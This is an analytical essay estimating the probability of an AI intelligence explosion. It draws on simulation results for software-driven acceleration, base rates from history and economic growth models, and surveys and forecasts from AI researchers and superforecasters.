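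In 57 percent of the runs, software alone produced at least three years of overall AI progress within one year, and in 18 percent it produced at least ten. Forethought rounds these figures to 60 and 20 percent. The last column of the table below shows what the probabilities would be if the pace never changed after the initial speed-up. I calculated these from the range of speed-ups alone.

| Overall AI progress | Simulation | Constant pace after the initial speed-up |
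|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 3 years within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 10 years within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year results are almost the same in both columns. This is partly luck, since runs that accelerate offset runs that slow down or reach the limits. But it means the initial speed-up deserves as much scrutiny as r, which gets most of the attention. The evidence for the initial speed-up consists of a few surveys and rough calculations. Acceleration matters much more for the four-month results, which are closer to what Chan and colleagues mean by an intelligence explosion.

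The speed-up also depends on the model's assumption that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1. If it were 0.5, extra labour could at most double research effort. There would then be almost no chance of three years of overall progress in one year, because that requires software to improve six times as fast as it does now.

Some other changes to the model matter less. In one variant, the company has to train new systems from scratch and shortens its training runs as progress speeds up, which changes the results by at most two percentage points. In another, AI takes over the research gradually, and the chance of ten years of progress within one year rises to 32 percent, probably because this variant starts with a higher r and more room for improvement. Growth in compute would raise all the probabilities.

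A commenter under the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* worried that readers would mistake the formality of the estimates for evidence. The warning is fair, although the paper says that nobody should trust its exact numbers. The paper is mainly useful for showing what someone has to believe to reach a given answer. For example, someone who is sure that the initial speed-up would be less than threefold and that r is at most 1 can't also expect three years of progress in one year.

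### From a range for r to a probability

Researchers usually publish a range for r, and a forecaster can turn it into a rough probability that progress would accelerate. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill gave a 90 percent interval of 0.727 to 2.094 for computer vision. Suppose that the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, which means that the logarithm of r follows the ordinary bell curve. The midpoint of the two logarithms is

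(ln 0.727 + ln 2.094) / 2 ≈ 0.21

A 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the middle, so the standard deviation is

(ln 2.094 − ln 0.727) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.32

The logarithm of 1 is zero, which is about 0.65 standard deviations below the middle of the bell curve. About 74 percent of the curve lies above that point, so there is about a 74 percent chance that r is greater than 1.

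This is only a rough illustration. Ho and Whitfill did not say that the uncertainty has this shape, and the same calculation gives very different answers for other fields, such as 97 percent for language models and 51 percent for reinforcement learning. For the chess program Stockfish, whose estimate of 0.83 has a standard error of 0.15, a normal distribution gives 13 percent.

Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed compute, which divides every estimate by three, matters even more. With it, the original computer vision estimate has to exceed 3 instead of 1, and the probability that it does falls from 74 percent to 0.3 percent. Someone who thinks the correction is as likely to be right as wrong would put the probability at about 37 percent. The width of the published interval hardly matters to that person, because almost all the uncertainty is about whether to apply the correction.

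A commenter on the same post doubted that estimating r was the right approach, and preferred to study what stops AI from automating real research tasks, such as its need for huge amounts of data. Studying these obstacles would help more with predicting when full automation will happen than with predicting what would follow.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar calculation for two kinds of returns at once, using 200,000 random draws of six inputs. Efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56 percent of the draws and capability returns in 85 percent. Both exceed 1 in 49 percent, slightly more than the 48 percent expected if the two were independent. They are correlated because both depend on how fast research staff has grown, and a draw with slow growth raises both.

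According to the paper, 49 percent should not be read as the probability of an explosion. The draws come from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. The figure also counts any self-sustaining acceleration, however slow. The paper's most useful finding is that the result depends heavily on how fast efficiency grows. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. A company with good records of its own efficiency could therefore make a much more confident estimate, whether higher or lower.

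### Other models and judgements

In March 2025, Eth and Davidson judged that AI software was likely improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, which would mean that r is above 1, but they gave no percentage. Five months later, the range for r in Forethought's simulation implied about a 58 percent chance that r starts above 1. That is only slightly better than even, which is a reason not to read "likely" in the earlier paper as close to certain.

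The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, focuses on a different cause of acceleration: research taste, the ability to choose good research directions and learn from experiments. The group expects taste to matter most because a shortage of compute for experiments would limit the value of faster coding. In 38 percent of the simulations, each doubling of research speed after full automation takes less time than the last, even if only taste improves. In the median case, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last.

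The group also estimated how long it would take to go from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. An Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff, and superintelligence is much better than the best people at virtually every intellectual task. With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the model gave a 26 percent chance that the transition would take less than a year and a 43 percent chance that it would take less than three years. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 percent, largely because the model left out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

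These figures look lower than Forethought's, but they are probabilities of a different event. The AI Futures Project starts timing earlier, when AI has automated only coding, and its endpoint is a level of ability instead of a number of years of progress. It also lets compute keep growing. Both groups still put the probability of a rapid takeoff in the tens of percent.

The group's 2026 update made very fast takeoffs less likely by simulating the training runs that a company needs before it can use its new ideas. One forecaster also allowed for undiscovered bottlenecks, which Kruel worries about. In a random quarter of the simulations, the forecaster set a six-month minimum for the step from an Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work (AI Futures Project). This slows some of the fastest scenarios but doesn't change the other three-quarters of the simulations.

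### Adding full automation and restraint

All these results assume that companies go ahead. Eth and Davidson describe what would happen "by default", if companies follow their short-term interests and social factors don't slow them down. The AI Futures Project's supplementary materials had implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but the group hadn't thought much about this, and some members had assumed the opposite. Since 2026 the group has forecast only what would happen if progress were as fast as technically feasible. An overall probability therefore needs a separate term for restraint:

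P(explosion) = P(full automation) × P(no restraint, given full automation) × P(explosion, given both)

Estimates of the first term have risen quickly. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to a bit below 30 percent. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The overall probability rises in proportion to the first term, so Greenblatt's revision would nearly double it without any new evidence about r.

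In their step-by-step estimate, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 70 percent chance that regulation would not derail AGI before 2043. They expected governments to act once computers that can think and talk threatened jobs and national security. They also gave a 90 percent chance that AI itself would not cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down. Multiplying the two gives a rough figure of 63 percent for the chance of no restraint.

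Chan and colleagues list several possible forms of restraint. Governments could limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period, which would directly prevent an explosion if companies obeyed. They could also prepare to pause particular research in data centres, or require companies to have adequate safety measures before they continue. Competition makes all of this harder, because a company or country that slows down needs a way to check that its rivals have too. Chan and colleagues also argue that governments have to prepare before an explosion starts, because it could outpace normal policymaking. If so, restraint that begins only after progress has visibly accelerated may come too late to change the probability much.

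Restraint is also hard to separate from the other terms. Governments would be more likely to step in if AI seemed about to improve very quickly, so the cases most likely to become explosions may also be the ones that somebody stops. Multiplying the terms as if they were independent would then overstate the risk. But the prospect of a decisive lead could also make rivals less willing to slow down, in which case multiplying would understate the risk.

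For illustration, take 30 percent for full automation by the end of 2028, 63 percent for no restraint, and the 41 percent from Forethought's simulation for at least three years of progress within four months:

0.30 × 0.63 × 0.41 ≈ 0.08

This gives an 8 percent chance that full automation arrives by then and leads to an explosion, though the explosion might come somewhat later. Using the 12 percent result for ten years of progress within four months instead gives about 2 percent. These numbers come from people who used somewhat different definitions, so they give only a rough estimate.

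Working backwards through the same equation shows what a sceptic must believe to arrive at an overall probability of one percent. If the conditional probability is 20 percent, less than half of Forethought's four-month figure, the chance of full automation without restraint can be only 5 percent. A sceptic who gives full automation a 30 percent chance would then have to be 83 percent sure that people would hold it back. One who gives it an 80 percent chance would have to be 94 percent sure.

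A sceptic could instead accept the 30 percent and the 63 percent but argue that an explosion would be unlikely even then. The conditional probability would have to be about 5 percent, an eighth of the 41 percent from the simulation. The most promising argument for a number that low is that a million automated researchers would achieve little without more chips for their experiments.

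## Base rates from history

Lists of steps and simulations depend on assumptions about how AI research works. A forecaster can instead ignore the mechanism and ask how often similar things have happened. Someone planning a new kitchen can add up the time each job should take, or ask ten neighbours how long theirs took. The neighbours' kitchens are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to be informative. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in the 1970s that people forecast better when they use such cases in addition to their own plans.

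Nobody has ever seen an intelligence explosion, so the difficulty is deciding which past cases are similar enough.

### Seventy years without an explosion

The most obvious record is that of AI research itself. The field is usually said to date from 1956, so by 2026 researchers had worked for 70 years without setting off an explosion. Suppose each year was a trial that failed. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases when he asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it always has. His rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that all values of this chance are equally likely at the start. After n failures and no successes,

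chance that the next trial succeeds = 1 / (n + 2)

After 70 failures this is 1/72, or about 1.4 percent for the next year. The chance of ten more failures in a row is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 0.88

which leaves a 12 percent chance of an explosion within ten years.

This is well above Kruel's one percent, but the rule starts far too high. In 1956 it would have given a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent in the first ten. Anyone who knows how long ambitious research takes would have rejected those numbers, and the 12 percent is still somewhat too high for the same reason.

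Davidson dealt with this problem in a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first trial, 1/N, by looking at other ambitious projects, and called the result a semi-informative prior. In the simplest version, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. With 70 failed years, the formula gives:

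| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Davidson preferred starting values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle. He drew partly on 11 successful scientific and technological efforts, which took a median of 75 years. He also used a finding by the research group AI Impacts that a notable unsolved conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year. He considered all these arguments fairly weak. His forecast was for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. An intelligence explosion also requires progress to accelerate, so its starting value should be lower.

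In this version of the model, a first-year chance of 1/N implies a 50% chance of success within N − 1 years. The ten-year probability falls below one percent only if N is above 920. A sceptic who uses this model to reach such a low probability must have thought, before any research began, that an explosion would probably take more than nine centuries. The 70 years of failure contribute little, since they lower the sceptic's estimate of the yearly chance only from about 1/920 to 1/990.

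### What counts as a trial

Laplace's rule gives about a 12 percent chance for the next ten years whether we count 70 failed years or 840 failed months. The estimate depends much more on whether a trial is a period of time or an amount of effort. Davidson also tried counting each 1 percent increase in total researcher-years, or in the compute of the largest training run, as one trial.

He estimated that compute became 10¹¹ times cheaper between 1956 and 2020. Over the same period, spending on the largest run rose from an assumed $1 to $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3. Together, these changes amount to nearly 18 tenfold increases in the compute used for the largest run. If that compute has grown fourfold a year since 2020 and continues to, the total is now about 21 tenfold increases, and the next decade will add six more. If each tenfold increase counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a probability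 of 21 percent over ten years instead of 12 percent.

Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4 percent when he measured trials by years, 8 percent by researchers and 15 percent by compute. He gave each method a weight of 30 percent and assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. His overall estimate was 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent. A commenter under *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the approach useless, arguing that a "first trial" is too vague to have a sensible probability. The objection has some merit, but using the formula at least requires people to state how hard they thought the problem was before they saw any results.

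For an intelligence explosion, the larger problem is deciding when the trials began. Davidson starts the count late enough to exclude years in which failure tells us very little about later success. In 1956, or even 2016, no AI system could do a meaningful share of AI R&D, so an explosion could not have started and those years should not count as failed trials. The relevant trials may have begun only with recent coding agents, or may not begin until AI R&D is fully automated.

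If the trials begin now, there are no failures to count, and Laplace's rule returns to 50 percent for the first year only because it assumes ignorance. With a starting value of 1/300, removing all 70 failures raises the ten-year probability only from 2.6 to 3.2 percent. But that starting value came from human projects and may not apply to research by machines.

Such a rate can fail badly when the researchers change, as it did in mathematics. If each open problem had a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a year, people would settle about 0.3 of 100 problems in six months. That fits djbinder's list of 100 problems reasonably well up to 2025, with fewer than one settled a year on average. Then 32 were settled in six months, mostly by AI.

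The 70 years are therefore evidence about how hard it is to build automated researchers, but provide little evidence about what such researchers would achieve. Better evidence about the difficulty now exists. Greenblatt estimates a probability of a bit below 30 percent for full automation by the end of 2028, taking account of what current systems can do, which Davidson deliberately left out.

### Sudden jumps in older technologies

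AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looks for leaps in 38 technological trends, from bridge spans to chess programs. It measures each leap by how many years early the progress came. If a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, 100 years of progress took five years, so the leap was 95 years.

Ten events produced leaps of at least a century that clearly broke with the earlier trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its earlier trend. Twelve of the 38 trends contained at least one such leap, and the average rate was about 0.001 leaps per trend per year, or one percent per decade. AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain leaps, so this rate is a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The two AI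 trends it examined, computer chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image recognition contest, had no leap of even ten years.

That one percent is the rate of single leaps worth a century or more of progress, so it gives Kruel little support. An intelligence explosion could consist of many small improvements in quick succession, and it need not bring a century of progress. Lowering the threshold to ten years raises the number of clear leaps from 14 to 20 (some events caused leaps in more than one trend).

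Lasting changes in the rate of progress are a closer comparison, and AI Impacts found several. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a discovery in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. The land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising by 164, around the time jet-propelled cars arrived. So even without self-improvement, technologies sometimes start to improve ten or ninety times as fast as before.

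The number of leaps also depends on how people extrapolate the trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships leapt ahead of trend eleven times between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential growth, but it was never more than ten years ahead of a curve that accelerates towards infinity.

### Economic growth over millennia

World output has accelerated over the long run, and economists disagree about whether it did so in steps or continuously. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, argues for steps. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years when they farmed, and with industry it is approaching a doubling every 6.3 years. Growth became more than a hundred times faster with each new mode, and another change of that size would make the economy double every one to three weeks.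 Hanson thought this could happen within a century.

He tested the approach by using only data up to 1900. A simpler version of the model forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version forecast only 22-fold growth. That version has also done poorly since, because the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, and doubling times show no sign of falling toward six years.

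There have been only two transitions between growth modes, so the estimated chance of another depends heavily on whether we count by years or by doublings of output. Two transitions in two million years is a chance of 1 in 100,000 per decade. But hunting lasted for about nine doublings and farming for about eight, which gives two transitions in about 17 doublings. The world economy now goes through half a doubling in a decade, so by this count the chance is about 6 percent per decade.

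Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a single curve to output since 10,000 BCE. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, his model is

growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output, s is a constant and B is about 0.55. Each doubling of output then makes growth about 1.46 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 68 percent as long. After the 19-year doubling that ended in 2019, the next would take 13 years and the one after that 9, and output would become infinite around 2060. Roodman's full model puts the median date at 2047, or between 2041 and 2060 depending on the data he includes. It gives earlier dates partly because it expects an economy of today's size to be growing faster than it is.

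Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast. In one variant of the model, where production uses up natural resources, output soars and then collapses to zero.

The strongest evidence against the model is that growth since 1960 has kept falling short of its predictions. A commenter under *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* expected this shortfall to persist for a while and thought it should delay Roodman's dates by at least 20 to 40 years.

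In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson offers an explanation for why growth has not accelerated since about 1880. Because ideas get harder to find, growth accelerates only while higher output leads to more people, who then have more ideas. That feedback loop broke once richer societies stopped having more children, so steady growth since then is roughly what such models predict. Automated researchers could restore the loop, because a company can spend extra income on more of them. If Davidson is right, the lack of acceleration since 1880 is a good reason to doubt an explosion without full automation, but it tells us little about whether one would follow full automation.

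### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looks for early signs of acceleration in economic statistics. He starts from a model in which capital, in the form of computers and software, can replace labour. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, production eventually consists mostly of machines making more machines, and growth rises without limit. In his simulation, where the elasticity is 1.25 and technology makes capital 10 percent more productive each year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

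He derived six tests from this model and defined the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of the tests and adds new ones.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's 2017 revision | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped as hard to measure |
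| Productivity growth rises | No | No evidence |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | No | Dropped because it could point either way |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Yes, but over 100 years away | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Statistics miss rapid productivity growth | No | Dropped as hard to measure |

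In July, six of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's 12 indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation and two gave strong evidence. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" of a transformation. Its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) had counted seven neutral and three mild for May. The indicator that moved from neutral to mild was real interest rates, which should rise if people expect explosive growth.

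Even the strong results are weaker evidence than they sound, because an indicator is graded strong if it ends up far above its 2010 level, which can happen when an old upward trend continues. Capital's share of income was already rising when Nordhaus wrote, long before AI could have had much to do with it. Productivity would be more persuasive, but The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts American productivity growth in 2025 at about 1.9 percent, just below the long-run average. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, sees a revival under way but told readers to wait for several more periods of growth before calling it a trend.

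These tests are evidence against an economy-wide acceleration that is already well advanced, but they would probably miss a software explosion inside a few companies. Stanford also averages each indicator over a year, so an explosion that took four months could end before the averages moved much.

### Technologies that could not do research

Hanson's paper also gives a good general reason for scepticism. Many processes grow much faster than the economy for a while, but almost all slow down when they run into the economy's limits. Very rarely, one speeds up everything else. Someone who knew nothing about AI except that it was a fast-improving technology should expect it to slow down too.

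But steam engines didn't design better steam engines. Nordhaus, who doubted that a singularity was near, still thought that AI differed from earlier inventions in this respect. He observed that going from two pilots to one doubles a pilot's productivity, while going from one to none makes it infinite. Leading economies also grew steadily while people still had to do the work, and Trammell and Korinek find that growth would not stay steady under full automation.

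The closest precedent for a technology that does its own research is the feedback loop between population and ideas, which accelerated growth until families became smaller. But this is only one case, and it took millennia. Growing populations could also clear new land and build more tools, whereas automated researchers might multiply much faster than the chips they need for experiments.

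## What researchers and forecasters say when asked for a number

Base rates leave out most of what people in the field know about AI. Surveys and forecasting panels are meant to capture that knowledge by asking people for a probability. The answers range from under 10 percent to over 50 percent, and much of the spread comes from differences in how the questions are worded.

### Hours, years or decades

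Kruel tried this himself in 2011 and 2012, when he sent AI researchers a list of questions and posted their replies on LessWrong. He asked, among other things, how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself until it was massively superhuman within hours, within days, or within five years. These timeframes separated an overnight explosion from a slower one, which his one percent claim had not done. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, declined to give a number. He expected the people who had built such a system to scale it up before it improved itself. He thought progress after that might be very fast or might run into steeply diminishing returns, and that nobody knew which.

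The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, and about 170 replied. Müller and Bostrom asked them to assume that machines could already do most human jobs as well as a typical person, and to estimate the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10 percent for two years and 75 percent for thirty. Among the most-cited AI researchers, the medians were 5 and 50 percent, while among people from a conference on human-level AI they were 15 and 90 percent. The thirty-year median was at least six times the two-year median in each case, and the two-year median was three times as high in the conference group as among the most-cited researchers.

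### Rating an argument

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) reports the results of its biggest round, from October 2023. Researchers read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. They then chose how likely they thought the argument was to be "broadly correct".

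*Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), an article for the Future of Life Institute, reports that 53 percent of respondents thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50 percent likely. This overstates the result, because the 53 percent includes everyone who chose the middle option, "about even chance", which covered 41 to 60 percent. Respondents were also rating an argument that progress *could* speed up tenfold. Someone could fully agree with that and still think a tenfold speed-up has only a one in five chance.

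Researchers gave lower estimates when asked more directly in the same series of surveys. In 2016 they were asked to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimates for the two years after that point were a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically and a 10 percent chance that machines would become vastly better than humans at all professions.

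Respondents also read only the case for acceleration before rating it. People tend to agree with survey statements, a habit called acquiescence. Showing half the sample the opposite argument, that diminishing returns will prevent a tenfold speed-up, would help check for this. If about half of that group also rated their argument likely or about even, the 53 percent would be very weak evidence of what respondents believe.

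A commenter under Grace's post raised a different worry. Only 15 percent of those invited took part, and researchers who don't worry about AI may have been less likely to open the survey. Suppose that only 30 percent of the people who stayed away would have rated the argument about even or better. The figure for the whole field would then be

0.15 × 53% + 0.85 × 30% ≈ 33%

The commenter acknowledged that the survey team had taken steps against this bias. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies to such concerns and says that people have underrated the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. Even 33 percent would be a large minority, though, which would make it hard to claim that the argument appeals only to a fringe.

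### Three times as fast before 2029

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a small pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. They defined the event much more precisely than earlier surveys had, using effective compute, which combines the size of training runs with the efficiency of algorithms, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase. They asked for the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024.

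The median of eight experts was 20 percent. The median of ten superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, was 8 percent.

A threefold speed-up is near the bottom of what Chan and colleagues would call an explosion, since a year of progress would take four months. But the deadline is strict. The last period that qualifies is 2027 and 2028 together. If progress kept its old pace until the middle of 2028, it would have to be nine times as fast for the remaining six months:

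1.5 years × 1 + 0.5 years × 9 = 6 years of progress

An explosion that began in 2029 would not count, so a forecaster could give a low answer to this question and still think an explosion will probably happen later.

The conditional answers are more useful. When forecasters assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose from 8 to 18 percent, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 percent. Most of the disagreement had been about whether AI would become that capable. The experts thought a threefold speed-up was more likely than not under a condition closer to full automation, in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained far more sceptical.

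The two groups also seem to have expected different futures. The experts generally took a threefold speed-up to mean that AI had reached human level, while the superforecasters were split on this. For each of four extreme societal events, such as a doubling or halving of the world's energy use in one year, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below half a percent. Asking both groups to assume a threefold speed-up did not close the gap.

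Because there were only eight experts, replacing one or two of them could have changed the median a lot. Only one had a doctorate in computer science, though all had some experience forecasting AI. METR warns that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude and calls the results only suggestive.

| Event | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machines greatly surpass people within 2 years of human-level AI | About 170 people, 2012–13 | Median 10% |
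| The same within 30 years | The same people | Median 75% |
| Technology speeds up dramatically within 2 years of machines that beat people at every task | AI researchers, 2016 | Median 20% |
| The argument for a tenfold speed-up is "broadly correct" | AI researchers, 2023 | 53% chose about even or higher |
| AI progress runs at three times its old pace for two years before 2029 | 8 experts, 2025 | Median 20% |
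| The same | 10 superforecasters, 2025 | Median 8% |

### A panel that asks about the neighbouring questions

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which polls AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty, and a median does not show either.

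In one of LEAP's first surveys, panellists read a description of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, and predicted what share of the panel would eventually say it fitted the world best. The average expert predicted 23 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, a probability the panellists had not given. For example, an expert who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and the rest something slower, gives almost no chance to a majority choosing it. The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the problem in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

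In late 2025, one round of questions to the panel was about the idea that AI research could set off an explosion in capabilities. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the questions covered scores on hard programming problems, the hiring of junior staff, company valuations per employee and the construction of data centres. These are reasonable things to track, but all of them could rise or fall whether or not each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner.

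The spring 2026 round covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost all desk work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Multiplying the 80 percent and 25 percent chances gives roughly a 20 percent overall chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

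Someone who takes these dates literally would assign a low probability to full automation of AI R&D in the next few years, and a lower one to an explosion. But AI R&D could be automated long before other desk work, because it takes place mostly on computers and AI developers understand it better than they understand law or accounting.

### Forecasts from people close to the work

People who follow AI research full time often give much earlier dates. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*), although he had spent much of the previous year and a half arguing that models lacked basic learning abilities and were less productive as a result.

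The boldest recent forecast is from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) all expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. This is close to a direct forecast of an explosion, because it allows at most a year or so between automating AI research and automating all other desk work.

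LEAP's experts, by contrast, had six months earlier put roughly a 20 percent chance on a less demanding milestone by 2039. The definitions differ, and LEAP requires a commercial product and a majority vote. These differences can't explain most of the gap, which reflects a disagreement between the two groups about how fast AI is moving.

Individual forecasters' estimates also change a lot. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave about a 25 percent chance of full automation of AI R&D by the start of 2029. By August he thought automation within three years was half as likely as he had previously believed (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). In 2026 he raised his estimate from about 15 percent to a bit below 30, partly because he had expected models to handle tasks about four times as long when the results were easy to check, and the true factor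 seemed to be about twenty (Redwood Research). Forecasters should revise their estimates on new evidence, but a probability that halves and then doubles within two years is not precise enough to settle an argument about a factor of two.

Most of these forecasts are for full automation, not for what follows it. Quoting Clark's 60 percent as the probability of an intelligence explosion leaves out the conditional probability that full automation, if achieved, would lead to one.

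### Researchers who were not asked for a number

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Twenty participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often citing a shortage of compute. At least 11 participants therefore expressed both concern and doubt, which is consistent with any probability from a few percent up.

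Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected it to need a breakthrough first. Participants explained this difference in several ways. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. A doctoral student said that academics who raised the subject risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and the more sceptical participants pointed out that companies have investors to impress.

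The sample is too unusual to show how common any of these views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through relevant conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts, some from an AI safety training programme. The interview questions also came with a second, stricter definition of an intelligence explosion, which replaced "exponential growth" with "explosive growth" beyond human comprehension.

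Public statements also avoid numbers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that there is "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond human understanding or control, and that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict. The paper by Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, describes the evidence for a radical acceleration as preliminary. The wording of both texts is compatible with estimates as far apart as 3 percent and 60 percent.

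Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't show that they think an explosion is likely, since a person who thinks it unlikely may still want to slow down because the stakes are so high.

### Selection and money

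People who expect AI to change everything are more likely to work at an AI company, to become AI forecasters and to answer questions about an intelligence explosion. This pushes up the average in almost every sample above. The Müller and Bostrom survey gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, since the enthusiasts' median estimate for the first two years was three times that of the most-cited researchers.

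Employees of AI companies also have money at stake. Their shares become more valuable if people believe their employer is about to automate research, so outsiders have good reason to discount what they say. But financial interest alone doesn't easily explain why the employees who signed the July statement asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. The superforecasters had no such stake, and their 8 percent estimate is still eight times Kruel's threshold.

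Academics have incentives too. If colleagues laugh at the subject, an academic who privately puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 20 percent has a reason to keep quiet or give a lower number.

### How well the forecasters have done

The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts, and later scored their answers to 38 questions on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups did about equally well (Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). General forecasting skill and subject knowledge seem about equally useful, so there is no strong reason to prefer METR's 8 percent to its 20 percent, or the reverse.

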